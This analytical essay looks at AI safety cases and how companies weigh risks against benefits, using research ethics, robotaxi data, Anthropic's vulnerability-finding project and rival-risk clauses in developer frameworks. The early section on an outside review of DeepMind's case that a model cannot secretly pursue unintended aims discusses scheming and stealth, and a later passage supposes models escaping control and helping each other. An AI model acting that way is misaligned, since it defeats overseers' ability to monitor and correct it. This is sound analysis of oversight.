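### Writing the doubts into the case

Another way to counter the bias is to record each doubt, which engineers call a "defeater", next to the claim it threatens. The authors then have to answer the doubt, change the claim or leave the doubt visible to whoever makes the decision. For our imaginary model, a defeater for the claim about refusals might be that the testers worked only in English.

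*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) shows what outside reviewers can find in a safety case. Google DeepMind published an argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The company argued that a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation to do this, and that tests indicated Gemini lacked at least one of these. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months.

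Reviewers of DeepMind's safety case praised the company for publishing such an explicit argument, but found that it never defined "severe harm". They had to define it themselves, as a single incident causing losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on release or written it as research.

The reviewers' most important doubt was about DeepMind's claim that a model would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm. DeepMind had reasoned that people cannot cause such harm under ordinary oversight, and that the model would be under similar oversight. The reviewers found little evidence for the premise about people and offered two counter-examples, neither of which involved stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and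 in 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes.

The second example is weaker than the reviewers suggest, since Knight Capital lost a little over $460 million, less than half their own threshold for severe harm. But the CrowdStrike failure cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone, and one good counter-example is enough to defeat the premise as DeepMind worded it.

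The reviewers also wrote "counter-cases", which are structured arguments that the system might be dangerous. These are much like risk cases, except that outsiders wrote them.

One of the reviewers' doubts is about benefits. Situational awareness and some of the skills that stealth requires also make a model a better product, so DeepMind is working to give its models the abilities whose absence is supposed to make them safe. The reviewers want the company to say what behaviour would show that the safety case no longer holds. A claim that the next model will be far more useful is therefore relevant to risk here, because it is a reason to suspect that the old safety case no longer applies.

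## Which benefits can be set against which risks

A board that has read a safety case can weigh the remaining risk against the system's benefits, but it can mistakenly count benefits that have nothing to do with that risk. Suppose the ambulance company adds a feature that hangs up on callers who seem to be pranksters. This saves the dispatchers a few hours a week, but it also cuts off two genuine callers a year, who die. The company correctly tells the council that the system as a whole prevents far more deaths than it causes. But the ranking prevents those deaths, and the city could keep it and switch off the new feature.

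Research ethicists call this mistake the "fallacy of the package deal". They have thought hard about it because a clinical trial usually combines procedures that might help participants with procedures that can't.

### Taking a trial apart

One example in *Does benefit justify research with children?* is a trial of a drug to relieve pain in children with cancer. The drug may help the children, but the trial may also include scans that have no bearing on their care. Researchers who defended the scans by pointing to the pain relief would commit the fallacy, because a child could take the drug without having the scans. Researchers do the scans because they hope to learn something from them.

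Charles Weijer and Paul Miller's component analysis, which they set out in 2004, is a method for avoiding the fallacy. As *The risk-benefit task of research ethics committees* explains, the committee reviewing a trial first separates the procedures that have a "therapeutic warrant", meaning a reasonable belief that participants may benefit directly, from those that don't. It then asks different questions about each group. For the pain drug, it asks:

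1. Do experts honestly disagree about which treatment is best? Ethicists call this disagreement clinical equipoise.
2. Is giving the drug consistent with competent medical care?
3. Are the drug's risks reasonable in relation to what the children may gain from it?

For the scans, it asks:

1. Have the researchers made the risks as small as sound science allows?
2. Are the risks reasonable in relation to the knowledge the scans may provide?
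3. Since children are a vulnerable group, are the risks at most slightly above minimal? "Minimal" here means roughly the risks of daily life or a routine check-up.

The drug's benefits do not appear in any of the questions about the scans.

In 2007, David Wendler and Franklin Miller, who is not the Miller of component analysis, proposed the net risks test as an alternative. They thought the distinction between therapeutic and non-therapeutic procedures was too unclear to build a method on. A scan ordered for research may reveal a tumour that doctors can treat, for example. Their committee would put every procedure through the same steps:

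1. Reduce the procedure's risks and increase its benefits to participants as far as the science allows.
2. Compare the procedure with the alternatives available to participants, including doing without it. If it is worse for them than an alternative, the difference is a net risk.
3. Check that the net risks of all the procedures together are low enough, and that the knowledge gained justifies them.

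The scans have no benefit for the children, so all of their risk is net risk. The drug carries a net risk only if the children would do better on an existing painkiller. *Three Steps to Protecting Pediatric Research Participants from Excessive Risks* notes that doctors in ordinary care consider a procedure inappropriate if it has any net risk, while researchers may accept a small one.

The two methods can lead to different decisions. Suppose researchers want to compare a new hay fever drug with a placebo, although existing tablets work well. Under component analysis, the committee should refuse, because no expert thinks a placebo is as good as the tablets. Under the net risks test, two weeks of sneezing is a small net risk, and the committee could allow it for the knowledge gained. Weijer and Paul Miller replied that the net risks test does not protect participants properly or explain how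 a doctor can offer her own patients a place in such a trial.

Their reply is persuasive where a doctor owes her patient the best available care. An AI company has no such duty to most of the people its product affects, so equipoise is hard to apply to it. The net risks test's comparison is easier to apply. The council can ask whether people who call an ambulance would be better off without the hang-up feature, and they would. But the result depends on which alternative the council chooses, and that choice becomes a serious problem when a company compares its model with a rival's.

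The two sides disagree about how to judge each part of a trial, but neither thinks a benefit from one part can justify a risk from another.

### Benefits from outside the procedure

Researchers sometimes count benefits that do not come from the procedure. In some trials of fetal-tissue transplants for Parkinson's disease, surgeons performed sham operations on a comparison group, without transplanting anything. *The Ethics of Sham Surgery in Parkinson's Disease* reports that defenders of one such trial listed two benefits to this group: free standard medical treatment, and the option of a free transplant if it proved safe and effective.

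Ethicists use the term "collateral benefits" for benefits, such as free treatment, that don't come from the sham operation itself. Guidelines from the US National Bioethics Advisory Commission exclude them from the comparison of risks and benefits, with good reason, because researchers could otherwise justify almost any risk by adding enough free treatment. Some ethicists still think that taking part may be in a patient's best interests overall, and they could be right about a patient who can't afford treatment. But the committee has to judge the operation, which free treatment doesn't make less dangerous.

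Collateral benefits are common in arguments about AI. An AI company might claim that everyone is safer because a careful company is at the frontier. Similarly, the ambulance company might offer to build the city a clinic or point to the jobs it will create. These benefits may be reasons to welcome either company, but the clinic will not help a stroke patient whose call the system has put at the bottom of the queue.

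It is fair to weigh a benefit against a risk if the developer has tried to separate them and cannot. For example, a model's skill at explaining chemistry may help both students and poisoners, and developers may be unable to remove one use without the other. In many cases, though, developers can separate the two by controlling who may use the model or which requests it answers.

### Who bears the risk

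Even when a benefit and a risk come from the same part of a system, they may affect different people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Clinical Research* observes that almost nobody objects when a healthy, consenting adult gives a kidney to an ailing sibling. People worry more when the kidney goes to a stranger, and more still when the path from the risk to the benefit is long and uncertain. This is often true of research, since a trial may help future patients only if other studies succeed, regulators approve the treatment and a company decides to make it.

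In each case the donor has agreed to the operation. US research rules set no maximum risk for consenting adults, though they require the risk to be reasonable in relation to the benefits and the knowledge gained. Component analysis caps the risk that children and other vulnerable people may run for the sake of knowledge.

A person repairing a road has not agreed to work beside driverless cars. If we treated her like a child in a clinical trial, we would limit her risk no matter how much passengers gained. But she hasn't agreed to human drivers either, and a society that needed everyone's permission for every risk would have to ban ordinary traffic. People accept traffic partly because most of them also travel by road, and partly because governments make the rules and courts can award damages. These are also reasons to accept driverless cars, to some extent. They are weaker when a fraudster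 uses a chatbot, because the victim may never use one himself and will probably never find out whom to sue.

Requiring consent from everyone would be too strict, but a single total leaves out whether the people harmed accepted the risk, which people reasonably care about. Imagine two taxi services that each prevent 100 injuries a year and cause 20. One injures only its own passengers, who knew the risk and chose the ride. The other injures only cyclists. Both prevent 80 injuries a year on balance, but the cyclists can object that they never agreed to the risk.

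### When the benefit is harm avoided

Benefits are hardest to keep out of a safety argument when the system's main benefit is safety. A driverless car may injure some people and save others from injury by a human driver. Since the risk and the benefit are both counted in road injuries, it seems natural to weigh one against the other, and refusing to do so looks callous towards the people the car would save.

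Engineers call a favourable result a positive risk balance. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* defines this as a driverless car presenting no more risk than a human-driven one, and gives incidents per mile as the usual measure. A German government ethics commission made the idea influential in 2017, when it said that licensing automated cars was justifiable only if they were expected to cause less harm than human drivers.

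In the same year, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, used the idea to argue for early deployment in *The Enemy of Good*. They compared road deaths if driverless cars were allowed onto the roads once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with deaths if the cars were held back until they were 75% or 90% safer. In nearly all the scenarios, allowing the cars earlier saved more lives, and in some the difference over several decades reached hundreds of thousands. During the wait, human drivers go on killing people, and the cars may also be slower to gain the experience that makes them better.

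This is a strong argument, and anyone who wants to wait for a nearly perfect car has to answer it. But it assumes that the car is already 10% safer, which somebody has to establish. In 2019, 36,096 people died on American roads, or 1.10 for every 100 million miles driven, according to slides from a talk by Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in driverless cars (Koopman (2023) is the source of all the averages here). A company that tests its cars for 10 million miles should therefore expect no deaths even if they are no safer than human drivers. To show from deaths alone, with 95% confidence, that its cars were 10% safer, it would have to drive them more than 20 billion miles. In practice, a company must rely on more common events, such as injury crashes, and assume that deaths follow the same pattern.

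The average driver is also an odd standard because the average includes drunk and reckless drivers. Koopman notes that alcohol-impaired driving accounts for 28% of fatal accidents. A sober, attentive person in a new car is much safer than average, so she may increase her own risk by taking a robotaxi that is only slightly safer than average, even if the same robotaxi would be much safer for someone who would otherwise drive drunk.

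### New failures and new victims

Better statistics could fix the choice of standard, but Koopman's other objections would remain even if everybody agreed on the average. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that industry safety standards concentrate on specific, identified hazards and assume that a human is supervising the vehicle. Engineers designing an ordinary car do not have to plan for a police officer waving traffic through a red light, because the driver will deal with it. Without a driver, they have to anticipate everything the driver would have dealt with.

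A driverless car can therefore be less prone than people to the usual causes of crashes, such as drowsiness, and worse at things that people rarely get wrong. An average that combines the two can improve every year while a new kind of failure goes unfixed, because that failure is still rare compared with the old ones that have disappeared.

The harm can also move to other people. In a separate paper on acceptable safety, Koopman and Widen warn of the "tyranny of a narrow net-risk metric approach". They keep positive risk balance as one requirement, but add that a driverless car must not transfer risk onto vulnerable people or drive negligently, and must meet regulators' requirements for particular risks. The car has to meet all of these requirements, so a very good average safety record does not make up for failing one of the others.

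The requirement about negligence matches how people treat human drivers. Someone who runs a red light and hits a pedestrian cannot defend herself by proving that she has prevented more accidents than she has caused. The same rule makes sense for self-driving software because the company that writes it can be deterred, and is much better able than a tired driver to stop the same mistake from happening again. This holds even if, as a defender of early deployment might argue, the rule exists to punish and deter people and a computer needs neither.

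These objections do not refute Kalra and Groves. If a car is safer on average, banning it until it meets every other requirement may lead to more deaths. But a government can usually do better by allowing the car where it works and restricting it where it fails.

### Waymo's record in 2026

California took that option in November 2026 with Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by the end of June. By Waymo's analysis, they had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) puts the difference at 841 injury crashes. Together, these figures imply that Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes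 where human drivers would have had about 1,026.

Waymo has an interest in these results, but independent researchers have also found a large difference. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million miles and counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo against 4.06 for human drivers, a 68% reduction, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The reduction varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles to 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

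Waymo also reports 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, which addresses part of Koopman's worry about shifting harm. Pedestrians are among the most vulnerable people on the road, and they seem to have benefited more than average.

Deaths are harder to assess. At the national average, human drivers would kill about three people in 270 million miles. A fleet exactly as deadly as the average driver would still have about a 5% chance of killing nobody over that distance. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, is also cautious because Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of those miles were driven by versions no longer in use.

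On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in every city it serves but kept offering rides on ordinary streets.

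Waymo also issued two recalls. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that each appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerns closed freeway lanes, which the cars entered in eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and in three more on 9 November. Nobody was hurt, and no car hit anything. At the end of November, the company still had no remedy except keeping the cars off freeways.

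The other recall concerns people directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision in which a Waymo followed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked the officer from view. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November.

The 82% figure is good evidence that people have fewer injury crashes when Waymo drives instead of humans, but it is almost useless for finding out whether the cars recognise a closed lane. Suppose one of the eleven incidents had ended with a car killing three road workers. Waymo's total would have risen from about 185 injury crashes to 186, and the reduction would still have rounded to 82%. It would therefore be a mistake to cite the 82% as proof that the regulators overreacted, or to cite the closed lanes as proof that the 82% is wrong.

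The eleven incidents also don't show that Waymo is more dangerous than human drivers on freeways. Drunk and distracted people drive into roadworks too, and a fair comparison would need the rate per freeway mile for both Waymo and human drivers. Under the ban, some passengers who would have taken a Waymo on the freeway will drive themselves, and some of them will crash. If Waymo's freeway driving was safer than theirs overall, the ban could cause more injuries than it prevents.

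The regulators had good reasons to act without waiting for that comparison. Waymo could give up freeways and keep its ordinary streets, so the injuries it prevents on those streets could not excuse what its cars did on freeways. The people in danger were road workers, who had not chosen to ride in the cars. The company also already knew about the failure. Similar incidents in May had led to an earlier restriction, and Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, reports that in June Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars that might drive past ramp closures into construction sites. Waymo gradually resumed freeway rides from late July, and its cars entered closed lanes again.

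Waymo's handling of school buses is a similar case. Claims Journal reports that Waymo updated its software in late 2025 to make its cars wait for stopped school buses. Most of the known violations happened after Waymo said the update was in place, and federal investigators are examining whether it worked. A company can announce a fix without removing the failure, and its average safety record will not show the difference if the failure is rare.

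### Software flaws that AI finds and people must fix

AI that finds flaws in software could also prevent harm. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model so they can find and fix flaws before attackers use them. Anthropic also searches open-source software for flaws and reports them to the people who maintain it.

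In this case the benefit takes several steps to arrive. The model finds a possible flaw, somebody checks that it is real, a maintainer writes a fix, and users install it. An attacker can exploit the flaw until the last step. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the open-source work, which stood as follows on 2 November:

| Step | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models found a possible flaw | 37,966 |
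| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| Those firms confirmed that it was real | 6,009 |
| Anthropic reported it to the maintainers | 5,087 |
| The maintainers acknowledged the report | 3,635 |
| The maintainers released a fix | 629 |
| Users installed the fix | Not counted |

Not every row is a subset of the one above it, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without the same outside review. Some of those may be false alarms. Even so, maintainers had released fixes for only about 12% of the flaws reported to them, and Anthropic warns that users may not have widely installed those fixes.

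Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports a lower count by one critic, Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. He found only 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that maintainers had received. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the 217 are the entries with the status "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger. The 629 includes them and also covers fixes by maintainers who never replied. Cornelißen adds that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and advertises its products in the same post as the count. The 629 is the better measure of released fixes, but either number is a small fraction of 37,966.

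Counting the flaws an AI discovers can greatly overstate the harm it has prevented. Suppose an AI finds 1,000 real flaws, 20 of which attackers would have exploited over the next year. Someone who counts discoveries might credit the AI with preventing 20 attacks. But if maintainers promptly fix 12% of the flaws and half the users install the fixes, the AI has prevented roughly the harm of one attack (20 × 0.12 × 0.5 = 1.2). This estimate is too low if maintainers fix the most dangerous flaws first, as they should, but discoveries that nobody has acted on still haven't prevented any harm.

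More of the reported flaws could be fixed within a year, because fixes take time to write. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quotes the count from 22 May, when maintainers had fixed 97 of the 1,596 flaws reported to them, or about 6%. That share has since doubled, even though the number of reports has tripled. The count also leaves out whatever partners such as Microsoft and Cisco have repaired in their own products, so the true benefit is larger than the 629 fixes counted, though outsiders cannot tell by how much.

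Vulnerability reports also make work for maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. By early November he had analysed 34 and found that 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company is short of people to check what its models find. Sending unchecked reports to maintainers who ask for them saves Anthropic's reviewers time, but the maintainers then have to do the checking. If a maintainer puts off repairing a serious flaw to read false alarms, the search for flaws has temporarily made users less safe.

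VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) raises a further doubt about how much harm the fixes prevent. Of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic, attackers are known to have exploited two. Garrity takes this as evidence against the project's warnings of danger. It could also mean that maintainers fixed the others in time, and the figure alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

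The corresponding risk is that someone uses the same skill to break into systems. Comparing the two is reasonable because the benefit is break-ins prevented and the risk is break-ins caused, but they can occur at different times. A defender has to wait for a maintainer to fix a flaw and then for users to install the fix, while an attacker can use the flaw the day they find it. A developer that subtracts expected fixes from expected attacks therefore has to say when each will happen, since the attacks could come in the months before most users have installed the fixes.

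Glasswing's benefits also come from giving the model to selected defenders. Suppose a company cited those benefits as a reason to release an equally capable model to everyone. The selected defenders would already have access without the release, so their fixes could not count in its favour. The company could count only the additional fixes from people who gained access through the release, and would have to weigh those against the attackers who also gained access.

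## Comparing a system's risk with the risk others already pose

If a company may count only the benefits that a release adds, it can reasonably ask for the same treatment of the harm. Attackers who already have an equally capable model gain little from another one. The usual term for what a release adds is marginal risk:

marginal risk = risk with the system − risk without it

The ambulance system's absolute risk is six missed strokes a year, but its marginal risk is minus three, because the old method missed nine. Neither figure includes the lives that faster ambulances save, so neither measures net benefit. A low marginal risk means only that things would be about as dangerous without the system, and they could be very dangerous either way.

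*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) explains that marginal risk is often easier to measure than absolute risk. Testers can measure whether novices plan an attack better with a model than with a search engine, even if nobody can say how likely an attack is. But the result depends on which baseline the testers choose to represent the situation without the system. Williams and colleagues list human performance, the state of the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. The same model could look dangerous when compared with human performance but harmless when compared with a competitor's model.

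### The debate on open models

Marginal risk became a common idea in AI through a dispute about open models, which anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. Critics warned that people would learn how to make weapons from open models, and defenders replied that this information was already available through search engines and libraries.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to settle such arguments. An assessor names a threat, works out the existing risk and how well current defences cope with it, and then looks for evidence of the risk that open models add. The paper found that earlier studies had usually skipped some of these steps. The method does not always favour the developer. When the researchers applied it, they found little added risk from open models that search for software flaws, but considerable added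 risk from image models that people use to make fake sexual pictures of real people.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications policy, took a similar approach in a report that July. It compared the risks and benefits of open models with those of closed models and other technology, and advised the government to monitor open models rather than restrict them for now.

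Findings like these go out of date. Two years after Kapoor and Bommasani's team saw little added risk in AI that looks for software flaws, Anthropic was letting only selected defenders use its Mythos model because the model was so good at finding such flaws.

AI companies have since applied the idea to their competitors. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Google DeepMind, for example, wrote that it might adjust its security if a model was not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. Meta's framework went furthest, treating a model as having reached the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophe would not occur "without this particular model".

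### Five companies with no marginal risk

Suppose five companies each have a model on the market, and the models are interchangeable. The chance of a catastrophe is 5% if at least one of the models is available and zero if none is. If any one company withdrew its model, anybody who wanted to misuse it would use another, and the chance would still be 5%. Each company can therefore truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, although together they impose a risk of 5%. Under Meta's definition, none of the five models would be critical.

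The mistake gets worse when a company uses its marginal risk in a net-benefit claim. Suppose the five models together bring benefits of 1,000, or 200 each, and a catastrophe would cause a loss of 30,000. The expected loss is 5% of 30,000, or 1,500.

| | One company's report | The five reports added up | All five models together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 200 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Expected loss | 0 | 0 | 1,500 |
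| Net benefit | 200 | 1,000 | −500 |

Each company measures its risk against a world in which the other four models exist, but its benefit against a world in which they don't. If the models are interchangeable, the customers of a company that withdrew would switch to another model and lose nothing, so the company's marginal benefit is also zero.

We could instead divide the 5% among the companies. The first company to release a model adds five percentage points and the others add none. If we don't know the order, each company has a one-in-five chance of having been first, so its average share is one point. These shares add up to 5%, but we can't use them to predict what would happen if one company withdrew.

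The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed harms of this kind in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one of his cases, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. Parfit thought that both had clearly acted wrongly, and that people who deny this make the mistake of considering only the effects of each act by itself. He argued that an act that makes no difference can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. He held responsible the smallest group whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. In the example of the five companies, that group is all five.

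Some courts reason in a similar way. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that protecting him would have made no difference, because the other four would still have exposed him. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable.

Even if Parfit's principle is correct, the head of one company is right to conclude that she would achieve nothing by withdrawing alone. But a government deciding whether to allow such models at all needs to know about the 5%, which it would not learn from five reports of zero.

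### When one company does make a difference

The example assumes that one model is as dangerous as five. If instead each model has its own 1% chance of escaping its developer's control, independently of the others, the chance that at least one escapes is about 4.9%, nearly the same total as before. But withdrawing one model would then cut the total to about 3.9%, so each company's marginal risk is almost one percentage point.

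Williams and colleagues think that the risk of losing control of AI is more like this second case, and could be worse if escaped models helped each other. Accidents also add up. If two chatbots give dangerous health advice, more people will receive it than if only one does.

Deliberate misuse is closest to the five-company example, because a terrorist may need only one model. Even then, he can replace one company's model with a rival's only if he knows the rival's would help him and can easily switch to it. It also matters whether he would gain by using both models together, since one may be good at a step where the other is weak. If 100 fraudsters use a company's model, and 90 of them would move to a rival's if the company blocked them, the company's safeguards would still stop the other ten.

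Companies also know little about each other's models, and even their own can be hard to classify. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards while it was still working out whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. A rival may exaggerate what its model can do and keep some of its safeguards secret. If a company believes the exaggeration and doesn't know about the safeguards, both errors will lead it to overestimate the existing danger and give it a reason to be less careful.

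### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI introduced its provision in April 2025. Section 4.3 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concerns models with "High" capability, which significantly increases an existing danger of severe harm, or "Critical" capability, which creates a new kind of danger. By severe harm, OpenAI means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If another developer releases such a model without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it may adjust the safeguards it requires of its own models in that area. It sets three conditions:

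1. OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause could lead to that, but Fortune's summary leaves out the conditions.

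The conditions are less strict than they look. Any of the five companies in the example could meet the first one, since nothing it did alone would change the total. The third prevents OpenAI from having weaker safeguards than its rival, but allows them to be only slightly stronger. Suppose four companies block 95% of dangerous requests, and a fifth releases an equally capable model that blocks 10%. If all four had OpenAI's clause, each could argue that attackers already have what they need, and lower its own blocking rate to 11%.

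Suppose the fifth company then repairs its model. Attackers can now use the other four companies' models, so each of those companies can say that restoring its own safeguards would achieve nothing. Section 4.3 does not require OpenAI to restore its safeguards once the original reason for lowering them is gone.

Under the framework, rivals' models also matter when OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, because the group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments". The three conditions do not apply to that judgment, although OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases.

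In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz partly defends the clause. He thinks it creates good incentives if everyone agrees on what counts as dangerous, because a reckless company frees its competitors to follow, and OpenAI's announcement will draw attention to the recklessness. But he warns that the clause would be an easy excuse, especially when the rival is well behind. He wants OpenAI to name the rival and explain what it did, and a trusted third party to confirm that OpenAI's model is no more capable than the rival's and has all of its protections and more. Otherwise, two companies could each claim that the other was reckless.

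These changes would deal with false claims about rivals. They would not help in the five-company example, where every company's claim is true.

The clause may not last much longer. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It was still applying the framework on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and said the model needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for regulators, has a simpler rule that if a model's residual risk is above the acceptable level, OpenAI does not deploy it without further safeguards. The passages that set out this rule make no exception for what rivals have released.

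### Anthropic's disclosures

Williams and colleagues trace Anthropic's provision on competitors to the company's first policy, in 2023. That policy allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. From October 2024, the company could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures, on the grounds that Anthropic's own addition to the risk would be small. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

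In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to keep its models' absolute risk acceptable regardless of what others did. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) counted this among several signs that competition was weakening safeguards.

The new policy has stricter disclosure requirements. Under version 3.4, in force from July 2026, Anthropic must analyse the absolute risk that remains for each threat after safeguards. Anthropic also says it will acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the total. Under these rules, each of the five companies would have to report the 5% absolute risk as well as the zero added risk.

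More duties apply if Anthropic finds that the industry's absolute risk is high and justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk. It must then describe:

- how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'
- how that comparison affected its assessment of the risk
- what benefits, if any, come from keeping its models available or advancing the frontier
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

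The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, normally approve a risk report. If marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, must approve it too.

This is better than OpenAI's clause in one important respect, because readers get the absolute risk whether or not the company relies on marginal risk. But the policy sets no level of absolute risk at which Anthropic must stop if its competitors carry on. It also does not define a "major role" and leaves questions of interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who therefore has some freedom to decide whether a report needs the board's approval.

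### Why a lone pause may not help

Anthropic defends the change by pointing out that the total risk depends on every developer. If one company paused to improve its safeguards while the others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace of development and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research, which could leave the world less safe. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

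Suppose a careful company's chatbot seriously harms one user in a million each year, and its rivals' chatbots harm three in a million. If the careful company closes and its 100 million users all move to its rivals, the number of people harmed rises from 100 a year to 300. Under a rule based only on the careful company's absolute risk, the closure would count as an improvement, with 100 fewer people harmed each year.

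The argument about research needs more support because it relies on a benefit that does not come from the model under review, much as the free treatment in the sham-surgery trial did not come from the operation. To count this benefit as a reduction in risk, Anthropic would have to show which research depends on releasing the model and how that research makes other companies' models safer.

The argument also depends on everybody else's behaviour staying the same. If a company's release makes its rivals hurry, the release's marginal risk includes the risk they add by being less careful. If pausing would persuade two rivals to pause as well, the company has more influence than the calculation suggests. Nobody can measure these reactions well, and a company that wants to continue will be tempted to assume there are none.

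Some of Anthropic's promises depend on what its rivals do. If it is about to build a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all competitors with such models can make that case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. The second promise could keep standards high if every company made a similar one, but a single careless competitor would release Anthropic from it.

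The natural remedy is for the companies to act together. In the example, a joint pause would reduce the risk from 5% to zero, although no company could reduce it alone. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for collective action among the leading developers, combined with government measures, to ensure that safety keeps pace with what models can do.

### A baseline that gets worse

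Marginal analysis is most dangerous when companies use it repeatedly. Suppose every company regards an increase of less than one percentage point in the chance of a catastrophe as too small to matter, and each new release adds half a point. Every release would be considered acceptable, but ten of them would raise the chance of a catastrophe by five points.

| Releases so far | Chance of catastrophe | Increase since the previous release | Increase since the start |
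|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 5 | 2.5% | 0.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 10 | 5% | 0.5 points | 5 points |

Every release passes the test because each company counts its predecessors' risk as part of the baseline. After ten releases the chance of a catastrophe is 5%, though no company decided that 5% was acceptable. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" dynamic, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of "risk creep". In a similar case from Parfit, a thousand torturers each turn up a victim's pain by an amount too small to notice, and the victim ends up in agony.

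This objection stands even against the strongest argument for marginal analysis. A careful company may be right that pausing would not lower the risk today, but its release may still become part of the baseline that another company later uses to justify its own release.

Companies can partly solve the problem by fixing the date of the baseline, so that competitors' later releases can't make a model look safer. OpenAI already does this for its High biological capability threshold, comparing the help a model gives a novice with the help available from 2021 tools. For one of its biological thresholds, Anthropic suggests comparing against a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

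The choice of baseline date still matters. OpenAI measures how much a model speeds up its researchers relative to their work in 2024. Mowshowitz argued in 2025 that with a 2021 baseline, the company would already have been very close to its High threshold.

Other industries also compare risks, but usually with a more demanding baseline. European transport regulators use a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the state of the art, so the standard rises as existing systems improve. OpenAI's clause instead allows a comparison with a rival that has weaker safeguards, which can lower the standard. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers.

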